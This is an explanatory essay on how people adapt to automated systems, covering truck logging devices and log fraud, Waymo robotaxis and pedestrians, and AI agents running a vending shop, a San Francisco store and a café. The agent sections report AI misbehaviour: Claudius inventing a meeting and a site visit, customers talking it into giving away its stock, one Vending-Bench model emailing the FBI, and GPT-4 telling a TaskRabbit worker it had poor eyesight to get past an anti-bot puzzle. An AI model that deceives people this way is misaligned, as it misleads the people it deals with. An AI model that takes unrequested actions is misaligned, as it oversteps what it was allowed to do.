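The researchers' explanation is that drivers who could no longer drive past their legal hours tried to cover more miles in each hour. Suppose a driver has 40 minutes of legal driving left and is 45 miles from the warehouse, which is a 45-minute trip at her usual 60 miles an hour. With a paper log, she would have driven at that speed and recorded her arrival as five minutes earlier than it was.

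A driver with an electronic log has 45 miles left to drive and 40 minutes before she reaches her legal driving limit. At 60 miles an hour, she would exceed the limit by five minutes and have to hope that no inspector looks. She could stop short, if she finds a parking space, and deliver ten hours late. Or she could average 67.5 miles an hour and arrive on time with no violation in her log. Driving faster would spare her five minutes of driving while tired, but it would make the last 45 miles more dangerous by increasing the energy of a collision, and roughly the braking distance, by 27 percent, since (67.5/60)² ≈ 1.27.

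Alex Scott and his colleagues call this "offense displacement", because one offence replaces another that has become harder to hide. By a rough calculation, it could cancel the mandate's safety benefit. Under the generous assumptions that tired drivers account for 20 percent of crashes and that the mandate prevents 43 percent of those, in line with the fall in owner-operators' violations, total crashes would fall by 8.6 percent. If faster driving made the other 80 percent of crashes 11 percent more common, it would cancel that reduction.

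The law limits drivers' hours to prevent crashes caused by tiredness. Electronic logging enforces the limit on hours, so drivers adapt to that limit, and they can comply with it fully without making the roads any safer. They have a reason to comply in this way as long as they lose money by arriving late or covering fewer miles. In 2015 the Obama administration proposed that drivers paid by the mile also be paid for time on duty but not driving. This would have reduced the financial pressure without measuring anything new, but Congress did not enact it.

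### Do drivers really speed more?

Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he said speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after. The mandate was already in force for more than three months of his "before" period, which also covered a winter that the "after" period mostly missed.

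Both findings could still be correct, because a fall at large carriers can outweigh a rise at small ones. Bryan thought drivers were slowing down because many carriers had bought devices that also report a truck's speed to the office. Owner-operators have no supervisor to receive those reports. If Bryan is right, the remedy for displacement is to monitor more of what drivers do, which has its own drawbacks. One could test his explanation by comparing small carriers that receive speed reports with similar ones that do not.

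Several studies before the mandate found that fleets with electronic logs had fewer crashes, but those fleets had chosen to install the logs and may already have been unusually careful. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reported that the government still could not confirm whether the mandate had made roads safer.

### What employers added

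FMCSA does not require the logging device to track a truck in real time or to let the carrier send messages, but carriers often buy one as part of a larger system that does both. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares the requirement to a law that everyone carry a telephone. Since almost every telephone sold also has a camera and satellite positioning, the law would in effect require people to carry those too.

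For *Data Driven*, Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, studied how companies used electronic logging systems, doing fieldwork at trade shows, law offices and truck-stop bars. She found that trucking firms and other companies built a good deal of further surveillance on the government-mandated device. According to Prospect's review of the book, employers can now monitor such things as drivers' routes, efficiency and even bodily functions.

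Employers also use data to challenge what drivers know firsthand about their own fatigue and the road. Levy reproduces an exchange in which a dispatcher repeatedly messages a driver who is trying to sleep, telling him that he has hours left and should be moving. The dispatcher expects the driver to use all the hours the law allows. When the driver later reports a bad storm, the dispatcher replies that the Weather Channel shows a small shower.

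The rule prohibits carriers from harassing drivers by using information from the device to push them into breaking the hours limits or driving while ill or too tired. The ban is much easier to enforce when a driver has exceeded the limits, because the log records her hours but not her fatigue. A survey of drivers at truck stops, completed for FMCSA in 2014, did not support the conclusion that electronic logging itself causes harassment. This is a reason not to blame the device for bad managers, who could already telephone a sleeping driver. But the survey came before the mandate, so it could not show what happened once nearly all drivers had to use the device.

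Drivers and inspectors found ways round the devices. Levy describes drivers who put stickers announcing electronic logs on trucks that had none, because inspectors tended to wave through trucks with the stickers. A carrier can also enable a mode for personal trips, in which the device records location only to within about ten miles and leaves the hourly readings of mileage and engine hours blank. This protects drivers' privacy, but a driver could use it to disguise work as personal travel. Trucks built before the 2000 model year are exempt.

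Many drivers told Levy that the mandate addressed the wrong problem. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, she says they pointed to low pay and long waits at loading docks instead. They also resented the suggestion that nobody trusted them to tell the truth. The distrust had some basis, since many had admitted falsifying their logs, but a driver who writes down a false time may still be a good judge of when to pull over.

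### What drivers gained

An accurate log can also protect a driver from her employer. With paper logs, a dispatcher could demand a 13-hour drive and leave her to falsify the log. If a genuine device records her hours, she can reply that the log will show the drive was illegal. *3 Ways ELDs Should Help Prevent Driver Coercion* (Cullen, 2017) reports one executive's view that FMCSA wrote safeguards against coercion into the rule out of concern for drivers. The executive works for MiX Telematics, which sells tracking systems.

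Some of these safeguards are quite strong as written. The carrier can propose a correction to a log, but it takes effect only if the driver confirms it, and the original record must be kept. Neither the carrier nor the driver may shorten the driving time the device recorded automatically. Drivers can see their own records without asking the company, so a driver who has lost hours at a warehouse has evidence of when the truck arrived and left. Amazon's pickers had to keep private notebooks for a similar purpose.

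Carriers that obey the limits also gain, because they now compete with fewer that ignore them. According to the University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices*, carriers with paper logs could drive more when prices for short-notice loads were high, and the mandate curtailed this. These benefits are good reasons to keep accurate logs even if the logs have not reduced crashes, but they depend on the device recording accurately.

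### Fourteen new hours by telephone

Many devices were easy to falsify. On 12 November 2026, FMCSA removed 121 of them from its list of registered models, and manufacturers withdrew another 12. Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* describes a government video in which a driver telephones for a "new shift" and has 14 more hours on his device within seconds. Investigators also found companies uploading false logs during inspections. Some altered logs implied speeds of up to 130 miles an hour. If a driver covers 650 miles at 65 miles an hour, a log that implies 130 hides five of his ten hours of driving.

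Drivers at Extra Mile International, a carrier with 200 trucks, swore that its device came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026). The consequences can be fatal. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* describes a crash near Williamsburg, Virginia, in which a truck killed three people. The truck's operator, Triton Logistics, was using a "ghost driver" scheme, which assigns some of a real driver's hours to somebody who is not in the truck. Inspectors said they found log fraud at least once or twice every shift.

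This was possible because manufacturers certified their own devices. FMCSA published test procedures but did not require manufacturers to use them, and its *Electronic Logging Device (ELD) Vendor Registration* estimates that registering takes 15 minutes. The agency announced stricter vetting in December 2025. It now checks a manufacturer's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device before listing it, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting for truck drivers* (2025). These checks may catch a company that re-registers a banned product under a new name, but pictures of a device cannot show whether drivers can phone a service to have their logs edited.

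Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) warns that many brands share the same underlying software, so removing one may leave another with the same software on the list. The American Trucking Associations, which represents larger carriers, wants independent organisations to certify devices. It also wants software to flag impossible distances and people to examine the flagged records, as FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* reports.

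Fraud also makes the improvement in compliance harder to interpret. An inspector who sees a clean electronic log records no violation, whether the driver rested or somebody in an office deleted five hours. Nobody knows how common such fraud was in 2018. A false electronic log may be more useful to a cheat than a false paper log, because inspectors have more reason to believe it. Investigators can check the log against other evidence, such as fuel receipts and toll records that place the truck somewhere else.

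Carriers have until 12 January 2027 to replace the banned devices. After that, inspectors will order drivers who still use them off the road. FMCSA reinstated one model within a week, according to Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026). In the meantime, drivers with the other 120 may use logging software or go back to paper.

The government has been less willing to curb the speeding. It withdrew a proposal to fit heavy vehicles with speed limiters. The U.S. Department of Transportation called the limiters a hazard because they would force trucks to go slower than surrounding traffic. The government does plan to loosen the rules on hours. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes two trials, due in 2027, that would let some drivers pause their 14-hour driving window or divide their rest more flexibly.

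A pause could help the driver with 40 minutes left if she had lost the time waiting at a warehouse, since she could stop the clock there and finish the trip at 60 miles an hour. It would not help if she had already driven for 10 hours and 20 minutes. The trials will test safety better if FMCSA counts crashes and speeding as well as violations of the hours rules, because violations will fall automatically if the rules become looser.

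## Driverless cars and city streets

An electronic log shows an inspector how a truck driver spent the day. A driverless car has no driver to monitor, so if people have to adapt to it, they will be the pedestrians, cyclists, police officers and road crews around it. Floridi warned that technologies could leave people little choice about such adjustments. The alternative is to build cars that can cope with streets as they are. American cities faced a similar choice a century ago, when cars were new.

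### How pedestrians lost the street

In 1920 most people in American cities saw the street as a public space, where children could play and adults could cross wherever they liked. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how this changed within about ten years. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Most people blamed the cars. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people signed petitions in 1923 for a device that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. The local motor trade paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one.

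The motor industry then tried to change how pedestrians behaved. Cities had painted crosswalks since 1915, but most people ignored them, and in Kansas City some women hit policemen with their parasols when told to leave the roadway. Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was an ignorant country person, so a *jaywalker* was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking. A Los Angeles ordinance that took effect in January 1925 required downtown pedestrians to keep to the crosswalks and set fines for jaywalking. At first, the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, and the offenders had to walk back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. Other cities copied the Los Angeles rules.

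In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton denies that this was a natural evolution or the choice of a democratic majority. He is convincing about the industry's campaign, but Cincinnati voters did reject the speed device, and Los Angeles voters agreed to pay for tunnels to keep children off the roads.

The Los Angeles rules also gave pedestrians the right to stop traffic by raising a hand at a crossing without a signal. The Los Angeles Times reported that nobody was hurt doing this because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

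### Ng and Brooks

In 2018 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose venture fund invested in driverless-car companies, suggested that pedestrians could help by behaving more predictably. Streetsblog USA (2018) reported his advice to them: "Please be lawful and please be considerate." A few months earlier, an experimental Uber car had killed a woman pushing a bicycle across an Arizona road. Ng told The Verge that companies should work with the government to ask people to behave this way, rather than build AI that could handle someone on a pogo stick in the middle of a highway.

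The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, claimed not to believe that Ng had said this and attributed it to a "Professor Confused". Companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and end road deaths. Brooks replied that if everyone could be trained to behave differently, the country could prevent its 35,000 annual road deaths immediately, without driverless cars. The psychologist Gary Marcus told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that if driverless cars were safe only when completely separated from people, the technology already existed: trains.

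Ng's suggestion is less odd than Brooks made it sound, because pedestrians and human drivers misread each other too. *The dance between pedestrians and robocars* describes a pedestrian who walks towards the kerb, planning to cross just behind a passing car. The driver thinks he is about to step out, brakes and waves him across, and both lose time. Brooks himself wrote in the comments under his post that cities and people would have to change, but gradually, over decades. He thought cities were more likely to confine driverless cars to certain areas than to accept poor safety.

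### What a robotaxi relies on

Brooks was right about the areas. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Before opening a service, the company makes a detailed map of the lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. The car works out its position by comparing the map with what its cameras, radar and lasers detect, and uses the same sensors to notice whatever has moved or changed.

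When a driverless car's software can't determine what to do, it can send a request to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path while the software keeps control of the car. This works less well when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered hundreds of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from staff, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion.

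The state also sets conditions. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes rules that the department adopted in April. A company must test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to run a commercial service. It must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can send an electronic order closing an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Police can also report a car's traffic violation to its manufacturer, which must pass the report to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases.

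These maps, permits and messages form an envelope without walls, so a pedestrian can cross its boundary without noticing. The change is clearer to firefighters and police officers, who could once direct any car with a raised hand. To direct a driverless car, they need training, a telephone line and a way to override its controls. SFist (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis still disrupted emergency responses.

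### Three cars in a closed road

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into roadworks. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs and he thought he was going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June for a software repair. It resumed freeway rides in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

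Even after the repair, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

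On both days the lanes were where a map would show them, but people had temporarily changed the rules for using them. The cars may have failed to detect the cones, or detected them and misjudged what they meant. Engineers could find out which happened by replaying the sensor recordings, and the two faults would need different repairs.

Another solution would be to adapt the roadworks, for example by making every crew broadcast the exact position of a closure. This would help with planned work if crews always remembered to broadcast and got the position right. It would help much less when police start slowing traffic without notice and move along with it.

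The incident on Route 101 also illustrates a weakness of fleets. If a confusing closure fools one human driver in a hundred, and drivers judge it independently, the chance that it fools three in a row is one in a million. But three cars running the same software may all make the same mistake. A good fix also reaches the whole fleet, but until it does, the mistake can recur wherever a similar closure appears.

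### 271 million miles

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless very good. The company reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers on the same kinds of streets have 3.77, so its cars had 82 percent fewer. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

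The human figure covers ordinary cars in the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. It includes drunk and tired drivers. Police never hear about many injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure, assuming that 32 percent go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars covered between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and Austin had a 4 percent increase based on a small sample. The IIHS could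 not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

Waymo would find it harder to beat professional drivers on safety, and its cars are more dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers, according to a report covered in the city's press. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, points out that one incident makes up a third of the report's statistical case. A Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of stopped cars, killing someone in one of them, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo waiting at a red light.

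Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so this evidence doesn't settle the argument about them. Crash statistics also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't hurt anyone. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed school buses while children might have been crossing, and Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that Waymo's cars kept doing this after a software update.

### A game of chicken

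A car that reliably stops for people could give pedestrians back some of what they lost in the 1920s. Adam Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) explains this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The game is similar when a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing at the same time. The payoffs below are invented and measured in seconds. Whichever side waits loses 10 seconds, and a collision is as bad for the pedestrian as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months.

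| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | Pedestrian 0, car −10 | Pedestrian −10,000,000, car −1,000,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian −10, car −10 | Pedestrian −10, car 0 |

Each side does best by going while the other waits. With a human driver, who may be drunk or looking at a phone, the pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the car keeps going is less than one in a million (10/10,000,000), so people usually wait even when they have the right of way. If the car always yields, the pedestrian loses nothing by stepping out and 10 seconds by waiting, so she steps out every time.

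Pedestrians who step out in front of a driverless car delay its passenger. If three people do this on each of 20 blocks, the trip takes ten minutes longer. Millard-Ball thought that driverless cars might become so slow in dense city centres that people would walk or cycle instead. In this case the machine would have adapted to people, and its users would lose time.

Pedestrians have this advantage only if the car has room to stop. A car braking hard from 25 miles an hour takes about nine metres to stop, so it will still hit someone who steps out five metres in front of it.

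Cities could respond with fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter jaywalking enforcement, much as they did in the 1920s, or they could give pedestrians more of the street. California has moved toward the second option with a 2023 law, mentioned in flyingpenguin's *The Waymo Problem*, that eased jaywalking enforcement.

The operator can also change how the car drives. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars have become less cautious and will now, for instance, cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Pedestrians' advantage therefore depends partly on a setting that a company can change without asking them.

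### How people behave around the cars

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the game of chicken with a real vehicle. They programmed it to choose repeatedly between full and half speed as a pedestrian approached. It was more likely to slow down as the two got closer, but this was never certain, so that people could not rely on winning. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contested encounters.

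That percentage is weak evidence about real streets. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and the volunteers had to take small steps. The experimenter also started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, to keep the contests even.

The three emergency stops are more revealing. A person on board could cut the power, and the volunteers involved said they had been deliberately testing this person and would have been less aggressive without the safety stop. People who were sure that the vehicle would stop took advantage of it, as Millard-Ball predicted. This may also help explain why the volunteers' behaviour best fitted a model in which a collision is only as bad as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people were mainly avoiding the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close.

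Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a virtual-reality experiment in France in which people hesitated before crossing in front of driverless cars. But they accepted shorter gaps when a driverless car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were coming in the far lane. This is dangerous because a pedestrian who crosses when one car gives way may step into the path of another. An Australian survey of 493 people found them more willing to cross in risky situations in front of driverless cars than in front of human drivers. A later survey, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025), found pedestrians more cautious around automated vehicles in all but one scenario.

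These results could reflect different stages of learning. People have good reason to be careful when they first meet a driverless car, but they may become bolder after watching hundreds of them stop. Researchers could test this by filming the same crossings when a service opens and again two years later, and comparing how often people step out in front of driverless and ordinary cars.

There is even less evidence about drivers. One Los Angeles driver told FOX 11 that he keeps his distance because "you never know how software is going to react" (*Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*). *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of people and robots in transit spaces, mentions a "halting problem" that earlier researchers saw with self-driving cars in real traffic. The cars sometimes did not go when others gave way to them, which left everyone unsure whose turn it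 was.

### Does better AI end the need to adapt?

A more capable machine should need less envelopment, and AI models trained for many tasks are making robots more capable. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a general robot-control model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. Robots running it put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms that had not been rebuilt for them, though they sometimes failed. Waymo's researchers had earlier built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on Google's general-purpose Gemini model. EMMA planned a car's path directly from camera images, but the 2024 version could handle only a few images at a time and needed a lot of computing power.

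Waymo's record with pedestrians supports this view. Its cars were involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Nobody had trained the pedestrians as Ng suggested. Some may have been unusually careful around a car with no driver, but even if their caution alone had halved the expected number, Waymo's total would still be 85 percent below that.

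A model that learns from human behaviour may understand people better but also copy their biases. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examines what happens when general language models decide whether a car should give way. It cites research on human drivers which found that Black pedestrians wait about 30 percent longer to cross than white pedestrians. A car that stops for everyone avoids this bias. Testers could check a model for it by repeating the same scene, changing only the pedestrian's appearance, and seeing whether the model's decision changes.

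People sometimes adapt to a company's decisions rather than to the limits of its machines. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars often pull into bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers, so cyclists have to go round them. Streetsblog NYC reports that, according to Christopher White of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, Waymo said that expecting its cars to respect bike lanes was "too high a bar" because customers expect to be dropped off there. If White is right, the cars could stay out of the lanes, and cyclists are adapting to a business decision that making the cars more intelligent would not change.

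More capable driverless cars can also bring more of the street under software control. A vehicle that needs fences, such as an airport train, can run only where somebody has built them, while a car that can handle ordinary streets can go almost anywhere its operator has permission to send it. With such cars, pedestrians have to change very little, but one company decides the routes, stopping places and driving style of a growing share of the traffic. In Los Angeles alone, Waymo has more than 1,000 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

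### Who can stop a fleet

Waymo can halt its own fleet, and it used this power to withdraw its cars from freeways in states where California's order did not apply. It can also refuse to serve a passenger or a neighbourhood. It directs every car by choosing the software, map and destination rules, while a remote worker can influence only one car at a time.

The DMV can halt the fleet or limit its size, location, speed and operation in bad weather. Emergency officials can exclude driverless cars from an area for as long as an incident lasts. City governments in California have no general power to regulate robotaxis. State senator Dave Cortese complained about this when freeway rides began, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Police can deal with individual cars. In Nashville, an officer moved a Waymo that was blocking traffic, according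 to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

Waymo has had mixed results in changing how its cars behave. It tried to keep them out of freeway roadworks, but in November three drove in anyway. This was a failure of control, though there is no sign that the cars were pursuing a purpose of their own. Waymo also took its cars off freeways altogether, a measure that did not depend on how they interpreted traffic cones.

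The DMV could impose its ban with little disruption because human drivers still make up nearly all of the traffic on California's freeways. Waymo's passengers can take a slower route or call an Uber. If most people in Los Angeles had given up their cars and depended on one fleet, the same order could stop them from getting to work, and the DMV would be under great pressure not to issue it. A regulator could stay free to act by limiting any one company's share of the traffic, or by requiring that a second company be able to take over the first one's busiest routes.

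## AI agents that run shops and hire people

Since 2025 the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs has given general-purpose AI models much broader jobs than that of the software in a driverless car, which can drive but cannot rent a garage or hire a mechanic. These jobs have included running a vending business, a shop and a café. The businesses are tiny, but an AI makes most of their decisions, so they test the argument about control more directly than ports or airports do.

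Each of these AIs is an *agent*, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a language model in a loop. It plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and repeats. This resembles the loop Arthur described in 2011, except that the same model can do tasks as different as pricing a soft drink and interviewing a shop assistant.

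### Claudius and the metal cubes

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. They called the experiment Project Vend and the shopkeeper Claudius. Under its instructions, which Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces in part, Claudius owned the business, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

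Claudius chose the goods, set the prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack, according to Anthropic's account of the first phase. It could also search the web and keep notes. When the fridge needed filling, Claudius emailed Andon Labs, whose staff came and filled it. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, so the staff also acted as its wholesaler without telling it.

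Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused to order harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It lost the most by buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers.

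On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist, then said it had visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know exactly why this happened.

### A boss that approved almost everything

The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius ran on newer models and had a database of customers and orders, as well as a stock list that showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so a person checked each purchase.

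Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which decided on requests to treat customers leniently. Cash approved about eight in every nine of these requests and refused more than a hundred. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price. In one message, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000, noted that $2,649.20 had come in, and miscalculated the amount remaining by about $64.

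Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, much as one error can affect every car in a Waymo fleet. A second AI is a weak check on the first unless it tends to make different mistakes.

People caught several of the worst decisions. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. After a colleague misled it about a vote, it announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters, who tested Claudius in their newsroom, talked it into giving away its entire stock.

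In these cases the customers steered the AI. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. A clever customer can gain a good deal of control over such an AI, which has little control over anybody itself.

### A shop on Union Street

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to run the shop at a profit. Luna, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, stocked the shop with books, candles and games, set the prices and hired two full-time workers. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people at Andon signed the lease and helped with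 permits. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but got one of the new employees to come in at the last minute.

By May, Luna estimated the shop's monthly costs at about $14,300 and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. This is consistent with the bank balance, which had fallen to $61,186 after five months, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), an average loss of about $7,800 a month. At that rate the money will run out in spring 2027, with nearly two years left on the lease.

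This does not prove that Luna is worse than a human manager. A shop that takes $8,000 a month and pays $7,500 in rent has $500 left for stock and wages, and would lose money under any manager. But Luna chose the stock, and a better choice might have sold more. Andon Labs could compare the two by giving a person the same budget and a similar shop.

Customers also have to adapt to Luna. A reporter from SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, wanted to buy a can of Olipop soda, but the clerk was not allowed to sell it. The reporter had to order by telephone from Luna, which replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. The clerk could have completed the sale faster, so customers use the telephone only because Andon Labs wants an AI to run the shop.

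Andon's café in Stockholm has an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The café had made more than $5,700 in sales by May but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them, according to Andon's account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

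On 14 September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for other companies to use Pion, the platform that runs its businesses. Those businesses were still losing money, according to iXBT's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

The argument that AI gains control assumes that firms will put AI in charge because it is profitable. Andon's founders opened the shop to find out what agents can do, and did not expect it to make much money. But agents have improved quickly. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* reports that every model failed when Andon introduced Vending-Bench, a simulated year of running vending machines, in late 2024, and that one emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. By May 2025 Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human benchmark, and by the end of that year the real vending business was profitable. Profit is harder for the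 shop and the café, which have to pay rent and wages.

### Paying for a pair of hands

Luna can run a shop without a body because most of a manager's desk work already goes through interfaces that software can use. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna listed Stripe for payments, Square for the kiosk and Gusto for staff administration. It found painters for the shop on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* (2026).

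Companies digitised ordering, payment and delivery so that people could arrange them without leaving their desks. A language model can send the same messages, so it can also have a crate delivered to a shop. When clerks at Rotterdam registered freight on clipboards, an AI would have needed a person's cooperation at every step. Luna needs it mainly for legal paperwork and work inside the shop.

Luna also sees the shop only through cameras and photographs. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. AI models can control some robots directly, but for now a human shop assistant is far more useful.

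Agents can also pay for single errands. In an early example, a 2023 test by the organisation that is now METR, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight. The well-known version of this story is misleading because the model could not use the website by itself, so a researcher operated the site for it.

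On RentAHuman, a site for AI agents that opened in February 2026, people list what they will do and what they charge, and an agent can search the listings and book someone through a software interface. Its sign-ups attracted a lot of publicity, but anyone can sign up without ever getting a job. Reece Rogers, who tried it for *Wired* that month, found that much of the work was promotion for AI start-ups. The number of completed and paid errands, excluding publicity stunts, would be a better measure of use. Luna hired its painters and staff through Yelp and ordinary job sites, which suggests that agents do not need a special service.

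Nobody can sue an AI, so the company that runs it is generally liable for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Andon Labs legally employs the people who work for Luna and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, Andon's staff sort out the wages. Someone hired for a one-off job is in a weaker position. A self-employed painter usually has no guaranteed hours, and if an agent fails to pay, the painter first has to find out which company was running it.

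### Who fired the late employee?

*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Petersson, Andon's co-founder, describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), but the logs of the firing contradict that description.

Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). When a staff member at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, Luna recommended a formal warning. The staff member replied that people had already spoken to the worker several times, mentioned other problems on the worker's shifts, and asked Luna to consider "if this is really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this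 reply, and people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson admitted that the staff member's question was leading.

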